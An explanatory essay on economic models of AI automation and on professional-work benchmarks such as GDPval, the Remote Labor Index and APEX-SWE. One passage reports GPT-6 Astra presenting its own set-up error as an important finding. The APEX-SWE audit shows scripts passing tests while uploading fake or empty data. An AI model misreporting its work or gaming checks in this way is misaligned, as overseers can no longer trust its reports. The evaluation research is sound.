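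When one side is ahead on every dimension, all the admissible rules rank it first. A lawyer who scores 0.95 on all four tasks beats both systems on the average, the minimum and the product. Counting passes can miss such a lead. With a pass mark of 0.6, B would tie with the lawyer, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden reject counting rules for this reason. The choice among admissible rules still affects the size of the lead, and therefore any claim that AI is "far from" the lawyer. The lawyer is ahead of A by 0.20 on the average, 0.65 on the minimum and 0.60 on the product.

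A system can also be ahead on every listed dimension and still be worse at the job if the list is incomplete. Suppose that system C scores 0.75 on each of the four tasks and its failures are independent, so it completes 32% of cases without a failure. If B's failures all fall in the same cases, B completes 70%, despite its lower score on every task. The job may also include work that nobody thought to list. In a June 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan asked readers whether they could divide their own jobs into well-defined tasks such that automating each one would automate the job. He suspected that most would say no, but would find the idea plausible for jobs they understood less well.

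The problem becomes harder when the dimensions use different kinds of scale. A comparison of lawyers might include hours worked, which have a true zero, and clients' rankings, which give only an order. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem that no rule can combine such dimensions and meet a set of plausible conditions. Reducing the hours to an order would throw away information, and turning the rankings into numbers by counting how many competitors each lawyer beats would be arbitrary. Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement, so overall comparisons may still be possible. They do not propose a particular rule, and anyone who combines hours with rankings still has to justify how much each counts.

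### When automating one task changes the others

A fixed list of scores also leaves out what people do with the time that AI saves them. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add this to Kremer's model. In their version, one worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the quality of the result is the product of the task qualities. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

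The economist Alex Imas and a co-author explain the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Suppose that the worker has h hours for n tasks and that quality is a times the hours spent on a task. With equal time on each task, output is (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker divides the hours among the other n − k, and output becomes:

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

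Output rises if θ is greater than the worker's original quality multiplied by ((n − k)/n) to the power (n − k)/k. In a job with four tasks, a machine that takes over one of them raises output if its quality exceeds 42% of the worker's original quality on that task. The threshold is 50% if machines take over two tasks and 63% if they take over three. It is 100% if they take over all four, because the worker then has no tasks left to improve.

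These percentages depend on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a contract will probably not make it twice as good, especially if it already had few errors. The less room there is for improvement, the closer the machine has to come to the worker's own quality.

Exposure scores add up tasks as though automating one had no effect on the others. Gans and Goldfarb argue that these scores will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. Their model also implies that firms may automate several tasks at once, because automating one changes the benefit of automating another.

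Tasks can also depend on one another through practice. In the model in *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. A lawyer who stops reading contracts may become worse at negotiating them, so the firm may have the lawyer keep reading some that AI could read. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore adds little or nothing to output, but automating the rest adds more because the worker no longer needs the practice.

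### Chains of AI steps

A firm may prefer to give a task to AI even when a person is better at it, because of the tasks that come before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm has to complete. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also have AI do several consecutive steps, which the paper calls a chain, and have the worker check only the last result. If that result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds.

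They assume that the steps fail independently. If prompting the AI and checking its final result takes time t, the expected human time for a chain is t divided by the product of the success rates of its steps. Their example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
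| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If the firm assigned each step separately, it would give steps 1 and 2 to the worker and step 3 to AI, for a total time of 35.4. If AI does all three in a chain, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The chain fails almost three times out of four, but each failure adds only the time for the short check at the end. Someone who compared the worker and AI step by step would therefore wrongly expect the firm to keep the worker on steps 1 and 2, because the worker is better at each of them.

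The saving depends on a final check that is quick and catches every mistake. If that check took a little over 9 units of time instead of 4, the chain would lose its advantage over the step-by-step arrangement. Programming sometimes allows such a check, but a legal brief may read well even if the AI misunderstood a case during research, and a lawyer might have to repeat the research to notice.

The order of the steps also matters, and an average of the AI's scores would not reflect it. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two it does fairly well are adjacent, the firm can chain them, and the total time is about 24. When the two kinds alternate, no chain is worthwhile, so the worker does everything by hand and the total time is 28.

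Steady progress in AI may not change work steadily. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until the model's measure of AI quality reaches 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easier step. Above that, using AI for both steps becomes worthwhile. An observer who saw little change between 0.6 and 0.9 might conclude that the harder step was safe from automation for a long time.

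To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined exposure labels for O*NET tasks with records of which tasks people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. O*NET doesn't give the order of an occupation's tasks, so they had a language model put the tasks in a plausible order. They also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. The catalogue has no data on AI use, so they matched its steps to similar O*NET tasks.

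In both datasets, tasks that people use AI for appear next to each other more often than they would by chance. Runs of these tasks are short, averaging 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes. When Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks across occupations, a task was about 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be one people use AI for if the task next to it was too. AI use in tasks two places away made no clear difference.

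The evidence on scattered steps is mixed. In the business processes, AI use is lower where the exposed steps are further apart, even when the share of exposed steps is the same. In the occupations, the estimates have the same sign but are too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues reported the finding without this qualification in an earlier abstract. They suggest that the order recorded by practitioners is more accurate, which is plausible, though business steps match O*NET tasks only roughly.

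All these results are associations, so they fit the idea of chains without showing that chains caused the pattern. Neighbouring tasks may use the same documents and be easy for AI for the same reason, and the comparison of similar tasks only partly accounts for this. The data also don't show whether a worker handed neighbouring tasks to Claude together or used it for each of them at different times.

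### How workers move to the remaining tasks

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers when this would happen and when there would be fewer jobs instead. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend the time on strategy and understanding what clients want. Better and cheaper legal work might attract more clients. If it didn't, the firm would need fewer lawyers.

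Autor had made a related argument in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). When machines make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Economists call such a step a bottleneck, because it limits how much the process can produce. If AI did 90% of a lawyer's work instantly, the last 10% would still take as long as before, so the lawyer could handle at most ten times as many cases.

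Automating a small share of the work has a correspondingly small effect. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) presents a calculation by Jones and Tonetti for the US economy, where software accounts for about 2% of output. If AI made software production infinitely productive, total output would rise by only about 2%, assuming software and other work are poor substitutes for each other.

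Whether a tenfold rise in productivity puts lawyers out of work depends on how many more cases clients bring when the price falls. Suppose the price falls in proportion to the lawyer's time per case, and let ε be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. The number of lawyers needed is then multiplied by 10^(ε − 1). With equally capable AI, about a third of the lawyers would keep their jobs if the elasticity were 0.5, but the profession would grow by more than half if it were 1.2.

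People also have to be able to do the work that remains. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across the economy, can represent workers who move freely to tasks that AI cannot yet do, or workers who cannot move at all. The remaining tasks limit growth more if workers are slow to move to them. A paralegal whose document review is automated may not be able to take over negotiations, even if the firm needs negotiators.

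Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, show that automating routine tasks can have opposite effects on different jobs. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Wages for accounting clerks rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, while wages for inventory clerks fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%. Gans attributes the difference to the expertise that the remaining work requires. If the simple bookkeeping disappears, fewer people can do what is left, and they earn more. When automation removes the difficult part instead, more people qualify for the job and its pay falls.

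Firms may also change which tasks belong to a job. In a model by Demirer and colleagues, firms weigh the cost of unused skills in broad jobs against the cost of handovers between narrow ones. For example, a university pays a professor's wage for the minutes spent wiping the board, because finding someone else mid-lecture would cost more. AI can make broad jobs cheaper by reducing the skill they require and narrow jobs cheaper by reducing the cost of handovers, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

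### When the remaining tasks stop protecting the job

The protection ends when AI can do the last task that needs a person, at a price the employer will pay. Autor's lecture gives a simple model of this change for the whole economy. While some necessary tasks still require people, the value of an extra hour of their work grows with total output. Once machines can do every task, an extra hour of human work is worth only as much as the computing it saves. People could still work, but their wages would no longer rise as the economy grew.

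Employers have a particular reason to automate the last task in a job that still needs a person. Imas and a co-author describe a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm saves some of that person's time. If this is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. They therefore expect jobs with few tasks to be at greater risk than exposure scores suggest, and they worry more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants.

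The argument about incentives is sound, but the number of tasks in a job depends on how finely someone divides the work, as in the O*NET list for lawyers. The firm's incentive depends on whether one investment would remove all the work that still needs a person. A self-driving system might do that for trucks on fixed motorway routes but not for city deliveries.

Wages and employment may be poor indicators of how close a job is to full automation. In the O-ring models, a worker can become more valuable with each task that machines take over, until machines take over the last one. Gans notes that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution may still be rising while the employer's alternative to the worker improves. If AI already did the research, drafting and interviews in the law office, the lawyer might be busier and better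 paid than before, but whether the lawyer kept the job would depend entirely on how well AI could negotiate.

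## What benchmarks of professional work measure and what they report

Companies and research groups have built several benchmarks to measure whether AI can do economically valuable work, and the scores differ widely. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them for Epoch AI. In February 2026, the best systems scored 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Depending on which benchmark they had read about, someone might think that AI had caught up with professionals or that it could do hardly any of their work.

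The three benchmarks test whether an agent can turn a brief and some files into a finished piece of work. The agent receives one set of instructions and hands in a result without talking to a client or colleague. Agents' Last Exam, the test behind the "far from human level" headline, has the same form, so none of the four would show whether AI could negotiate for the law office.

### Where the tasks come from

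OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations chosen using economic statistics. They are the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital work made up at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the benchmark's tasks based on work they had done. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

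APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote the tasks, and reviewers, partly with the help of language models, revised them to be harder for AI. Brand and Burnham could not tell how much this made the tasks less typical of the job. In one task, the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as EU law defines it. The agent's folder contains the relevant documents, but also another client's files and material on privacy laws outside the EU.

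The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had sold on the online marketplace Upwork for an average of $600 each. Judges must be able to see or hear the results, so most of the projects are in fields such as product design, video and architecture. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features.

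Agents' Last Exam also uses projects that professionals completed in 55 fields of digital work. Sun and colleagues accept a project only if someone can check the result against clear criteria, preferably with a program. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original's. This makes the scoring more objective but favours work with a known right answer over work in which the professional decides what the answer should be.

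| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them from experience | Professionals wrote them, and reviewers made them harder for AI | Projects sold on Upwork | Projects that experts had completed |
| Fields | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing tasks | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 23 freelance fields, mostly with visual results | 55 fields in 13 industry groups |
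| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) | 1,490 (about 150 public) |
| Human time per task | 7 hours on average | 2 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Days or weeks |
| Materials | Relevant files only | Relevant files among many irrelevant ones | Client's brief and relevant files | Task description and input files |
| Tools | Web search and code, or the chatbot's own website | 79 tools for files, documents and code, without web access | Web access and, since July 2026, a desktop with over 30 applications | A computer with the software for the task |
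| Scoring | Professionals compare unlabelled AI and human work | A language model checks the answer against a list of criteria | People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's | Mostly automatic checks, with full credit required for a pass |
| Headline figure | Win-or-tie rate of 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | Automation rate of 15.8% (July 2026) | Full-pass rate of 24.0% (October 2026) |

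The human times vary in reliability. According to Brand and Burnham, experts did all the GDPval tasks to establish the average time, but only some of the APEX-Agents tasks. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index reported their own hours from memory or records, though these hours correlate well with what clients paid. A few very long projects raise the index's average. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reported a median of 11.5 hours.

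### What a win-or-tie rate of 74% means

For GDPval, a grader from the relevant occupation reads the request and ranks two or more results without knowing who produced them. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. In the first study, each model did the 220 public tasks three times and three graders judged every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

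By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a win-or-tie rate of 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Graders preferred the professional's work in the other 26% of comparisons, so they preferred the model's work more than twice as often. At parity, with the same share of ties, each side would have won 43% of comparisons and the model's win-or-tie rate would have been 57%. The model was therefore already past parity on these tasks.

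Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognised some of the AI's work by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence, although an average over many is much better. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks are written for a date that has since passed. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

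The rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. In the first study, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to provide promised files. An employer can fix an ugly slide in minutes, but still has to do the whole task if the report is missing.

### Why the same model scored over 70% and under 3%

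Two versions of GPT-5.2 scored 71% and 74% on GDPval, while GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, or 6 of 240 projects, so differences between AI systems do not explain the gap between the two benchmarks. The kind of scoring doesn't explain much of it either, since people compare the AI's work with a professional's in both.

The most obvious difference is in what the agent has to produce. Most GDPval tasks require text, spreadsheets or slides, and AI systems were much better at these than at video, music or 3D models. An agent that writes a good report on an insurance claim may still be unable to make an animation of earbuds.

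The tools also made the visual work harder. Agents on the Remote Labor Index worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable. In another set-up, agents made videos with a separate video model that often got written words wrong, so an otherwise capable agent would hand in an advertisement with misspelt text. In the first round of tests, agents had only one hour for each project and little suitable software.

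Task length doesn't account for the order of the three scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, at about two hours, but its top score was well below GDPval's. The Center for AI Safety also found that longer projects in the Remote Labor Index were no harder for AI than shorter ones.

APEX-Agents also differs from GDPval in that its tasks were revised to make them harder, and its agents have to find the right documents among the wrong ones, while GDPval gives them only what they need. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when they received less of the context, so some of its high scores depend on somebody having prepared the task well. The 79 tools in APEX-Agents may also have hindered the agents. Many merely wrap well-known programming tools that the models could probably have used directly, and the agent has to manage the collection itself.

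The 30% is also a different kind of figure. It comes from checking answers against a list of criteria, without comparing them to a professional's, so it doesn't measure how far AI's performance was from a corporate lawyer's.

The benchmarks differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the 70-point gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from the type of work and how much from the tools. Testing the same agent, with the same software and time limit, on written and visual projects from the same clients would help separate the two. The scores are still compatible, since AI in early 2026 could often match a professional on a well-prepared report but very seldom on a commissioned animation.

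### The Remote Labor Index from October 2025 to July 2026

Scores on freelance projects soon rose. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) published the first results in October 2025, when the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% (6 of 240 projects). By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 4.2% (10 projects). In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5.

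The models succeeded on so few projects that some of the differences between them could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 15 projects and Opus 4.8 on 20, a gap too small to show with confidence that Opus is better. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, behind much older systems, but that is only three projects fewer than the best agent at launch. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's true success rate is probably between 11% and 20%, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce its 18-project lead over Opus 4.8.

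Both the models and the test setup changed between October and July. The Center for AI Safety ran the new models in Claude Code and Codex, the agent programs that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to software developers, and added a tool for operating a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Agents had over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. The computing budget for each project was up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

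The new set-up also includes a second agent as a critic. After the first agent finishes a draft, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the client's brief. The first agent then revises the draft, and the two repeat this until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety says that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and that the critic improved the results, but it gives no separate figure for the improvement.

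The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore combines better models with better working conditions. Separating the two effects would require running an old model in the new set-up or a new model in the old one, and the July results include neither. However, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with more software installed and a longer time limit, so those changes can't have been enough to reach 15.8% without a better model, a critic or a larger budget.

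The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 has fewer confounds because both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center set both limits so that few projects would reach them, and the extra money mostly covered higher prices. The difference between 8.3% and 15.8% is probably due mainly to the model.

An automation rate is also a poor guide to savings. If every project had used its full $150 budget, computing would have cost about $950 per acceptable result ($150/0.158), compared with the $600 that clients had paid on average. The actual cost was lower because most projects stayed under the limit, but a client would also need someone to review all 240 results to find the 38 acceptable ones.

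Many of the failures in July were closer to professional work than the score reflects. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5 produced a 3D model and images that were much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded, and the Center considered the result unprofessional. Under this scoring rule, the ring counts the same as submitting nothing, although a jeweller who could fix the prongs in an hour would see a large difference between the two.

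### Why some reports say 15.8% and others 16.1%

Both figures describe Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and suspended access a few days later, after the US government banned its use by non-citizens on security grounds. As a result, evaluators could judge its work on only 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of those, the figure given in the Center's newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, and in much of the press coverage. The Decoder reports that the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22.

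The figures are consistent with 35 successes, which is 16.1% of 218 projects and 14.6% of 240. The later figure of 15.8% is consistent with 38 successes out of 240. The Center would get that result if it had tested the remaining 22 projects after access returned on 1 July and Fable 5 had succeeded on three of them. In that case, the fall from 16.1% to 15.8% would be due only to the added projects and would not mean that the model got worse.

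### How much the scaffold matters

Agents' Last Exam provides better evidence on scaffolds because Sun and colleagues ran the same models in several scaffolds. GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of the tasks in Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% in Claude Code, made by the model's own developer, and 20.4% in Cursor. GPT-5.5's pass rate varied less, from 19.1% to 24.0%.

A low score can therefore result from the scaffold rather than the model. Someone who tried GPT-5.4 only in Codex would have missed almost two thirds of what it could do. But the choice of model usually matters more. Sun and colleagues found that, among well-engineered systems, it accounted for about three times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of scaffold.

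Higher spending did not reliably raise the pass rate. Fable 5 in Claude Code cost about $2,400 over the three difficulty levels and passed 22.0% of the tasks. Composer 2.5, a model from the makers of Cursor, cost under $90 and passed 20.4%, a difference of two or three tasks. A longer time limit would probably not have helped much either, because only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit.

Simple instructions can also improve results. Patwardhan and colleagues found that over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, which a person would have spotted at once. The model could spot them too, but it converted its files to images and checked them in only 15% of runs. When the researchers told it to do this before handing in its work, the share rose to 97%, the squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

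### Agents' Last Exam as a whole and at its hardest

The best overall result in the October 2026 revision of Agents' Last Exam is 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three overlapping groups:

| Group | Tasks | Full passes | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

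The figures are for GPT-5.5 in Codex. On the Last-Exam group, no system scored above 2.6% (one task out of 38), and the main systems averaged below 1%. A headline could therefore give the best AI's score as 38%, 24% or almost nothing, depending on the group.

The Near-Term group contains tasks that current agents can partly complete, and the Last-Exam group contains tasks that most of these agents fail, so the groups are not samples of easy and hard professional work. A score near zero on the Last-Exam group follows almost directly from how Sun and colleagues define it. The score shows that such tasks exist and gives later models something to improve on, but it doesn't show how much of an architect's or accountant's week consists of them.

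The Full-Spectrum group is more useful for comparing fields because it has at least one task from each of the 55, though one task is far too few to judge a field. On the whole public set, with partial credit, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 50–55% on business and legal tasks, higher in computational mathematics, and below 25% in education.

Sun and colleagues also examined why Claude Opus 4.7 failed in Claude Code. In about three quarters of the failures, it misunderstood the task or chose a bad approach. It often wrote a quick script where a professional would have opened specialist software. About a third of the public tasks are meant mainly for programs with a graphical interface, yet most agents seldom used one. Someone without the relevant training might make the same mistake, so at least some of these failures reflect a lack of professional knowledge rather than difficulty using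 a graphical interface.

The top score of 24.0% in October is close to the "below 25%" that The College Fix reported in July, after the first results came out in June. The October results come from models that were already available by early July, such as GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so the similar scores are not evidence that AI stopped improving over the summer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release announcement for that newer model, lists Agents' Last Exam among the computer-use tests on which the model does well. A figure from such an announcement is comparable with GPT-5.5's 24.0% pass rate only if it counts full passes on the same public tasks. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 averages about 42% over the three groups, so comparing one model's average score with another's pass rate could show an 18-point gain between two equally good models. The time limit and scaffold would also have to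 match, and OpenAI changed Codex to make it faster at operating a computer when it released GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra would probably still do better than GPT-5.5. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra takes about half as long. Agents that are better at using graphical programs should avoid them less often, but that alone would not give a model the specialist knowledge that Opus 4.7 lacked.

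### Results for the newest models

Scores on APEX-Agents rose more in 2026 than scores on the other three benchmarks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% in September, compared with a top score of 30% in February. The models had improved a great deal, but Mercor had also moved to version 1.1 of the tasks, so the increase may partly reflect a change in the test. Opus 5.5 was two points behind Sonnet 5.5, well within the margin of error of almost five points.

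Mercor also has a separate accounting test, in which agents work with accounting software, spreadsheets and PDF files. Opus 5.5 led with 61.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. These scores reflect an accountant's work more closely than an average over bankers, consultants and lawyers does.

Newer scores under the name GDPval can also be misleading. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which a language model compares the work of different AI systems. Brand and Burnham point out that this version includes no human work. It can show that one model is better than another, but its scores can't be compared with the 74%.

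Critics also object to the choice of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy or from the O*NET list, because the effects of AI are so uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. In November 2026 they ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it bad at software engineering. Their choice of fields makes sense for a company deciding which expensive model to buy, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about professionals in general, since GDPx deliberately leaves out fields such as government and real estate.

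Epoch AI has extended Anson Ho's experiment to the work of other staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues judged the results by the criteria they would use for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

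Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. The criteria the models met were often the easier ones. The models suggested promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the result of this set-up mistake as an important finding about the models it was testing.

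In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This is the most recent evidence that the best models cannot simply take over such work. However, it comes from one small research organisation whose staff wrote the tasks and set the standard.

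The set of tasks also changes as AI improves. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The score therefore excludes work that people have already begun to hand over to AI.

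## What a benchmark score leaves out of the job

In November 2026, Mercor listed Claude Opus 5.5 as passing 67.6% of the tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. Concluding from this score that the model can do two thirds of a software engineer's job requires assuming that the tests reject bad work, that the model would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind, and that the job consists of such tasks.

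Researchers who study exams would call this a question of validity. Hua and colleagues cite the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued that no test is valid in itself. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion from the scores. A written driving test may be good evidence that someone knows the traffic rules and poor evidence that they can park. Michael Kane, another specialist in testing, described the reasoning from a performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. For a benchmark of professional work, the chain looks roughly like this:

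| Inference | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From the output to the score | The scoring accepts good work and rejects bad work | The tests check that a file exists but not what it contains |
| From the score to the ability | The system would do about as well on similar tasks that are new to it | The system saw the solutions during training |
| From the ability to the job | The tasks and conditions resemble those of the job | The job also requires a manager's approval, which the test leaves out |

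### The four-field record

Hua and colleagues want benchmark developers to publish a one-page record with four fields. The represented activity is the type of work, such as design or record-keeping. The tested setting covers the materials, the tools, the system's role and where in the workflow it starts. The required work product is what the next person or system needs to continue the work. The evaluated result is the part of that product the scoring checks.

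Comparing the work product with the evaluated result shows what the score leaves out. Hua and colleagues call an unscored requirement an evaluation gap if the task's instructions or the benchmark's claims mention it, and a scope boundary if it comes only from knowing how such work is usually done. With a scope boundary, the score is still valid for what the developers claimed, but not for broader conclusions about the job.

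One GDPval task, writing a tool to assess the risk of giving federal grants to different applicants, has omissions of both kinds. In a real agency, an official would have to approve the tool and someone would have to file it. GDPval doesn't claim to cover these steps, so their omission is a scope boundary. The instructions also require the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the published marking scheme doesn't check this, which is an evaluation gap. The professionals who compare whole pieces of work for GDPval's main score might still notice if the tool doesn't work for some types of applicant.

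### An upload with the wrong data

Hua and colleagues' clearest example comes from APEX-SWE. The agent receives a file of user records, users.csv, and has to write a script that uploads it to cloud storage.

| Field | Entry for this task |
|---|---|
| Represented activity | Carrying out a set procedure, and record-keeping |
| Tested setting | The file, login details and a simulated cloud service; the task starts with a written request and ends before anyone puts the script into use |
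| Required work product | A working script, and an uploaded file with the same rows as users.csv |
| Evaluated result | Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

No test compares the uploaded rows with the original. Hua and colleagues wrote three deliberately faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. When they added one check that compared the rows, it rejected the faulty scripts and still accepted the correct one.

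They then examined the tests for all 25 public tasks in the Integration part of APEX-SWE, in which agents connect business and cloud services. In 12 tasks, the tests check every part of the main result that the source data determine. In 10 they check only some of it, and in 3 they check none, so an agent could alter data in 13 of the 25 tasks and still pass. Eleven of these 13 tasks produce many records, while most of the fully checked tasks produce a single record or value. One task asks for an archive of old customer support tickets. A script can pass all 14 tests without contacting the ticket system if it uploads an empty table and reports that it archived zero tickets.

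The researchers ran faulty scripts for only two of the tasks and judged the rest by reading the test code. They also didn't look at what AI agents had submitted, so the audit shows which errors the tests would miss but not how often agents make them. An agent that follows the instructions will upload the real rows and pass legitimately. The audit therefore doesn't justify cutting APEX-SWE scores in half, but a pass on one of the 13 tasks is weak evidence that an agent keeps accurate records.

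### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Another way to check a benchmark's scoring is to take work that passed and show it to the people who would have to accept it. The evaluation organisation METR did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent changes the project's code, and automated tests check the result. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

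Maintainers disagree with one another when they review code, so METR also gave them 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR scored the AI models relative to that rate. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, it would score 34/68, or 50%. On this scale, the five models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than they did on the automatic tests. About half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been good enough for the maintainers to accept.

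Some of the rejected changes ignored the project's conventions or were badly written. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the problem. A client might tolerate unconventional or badly written code, but the tests had also accepted changes that did not do what the task asked.

The agents had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the code. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

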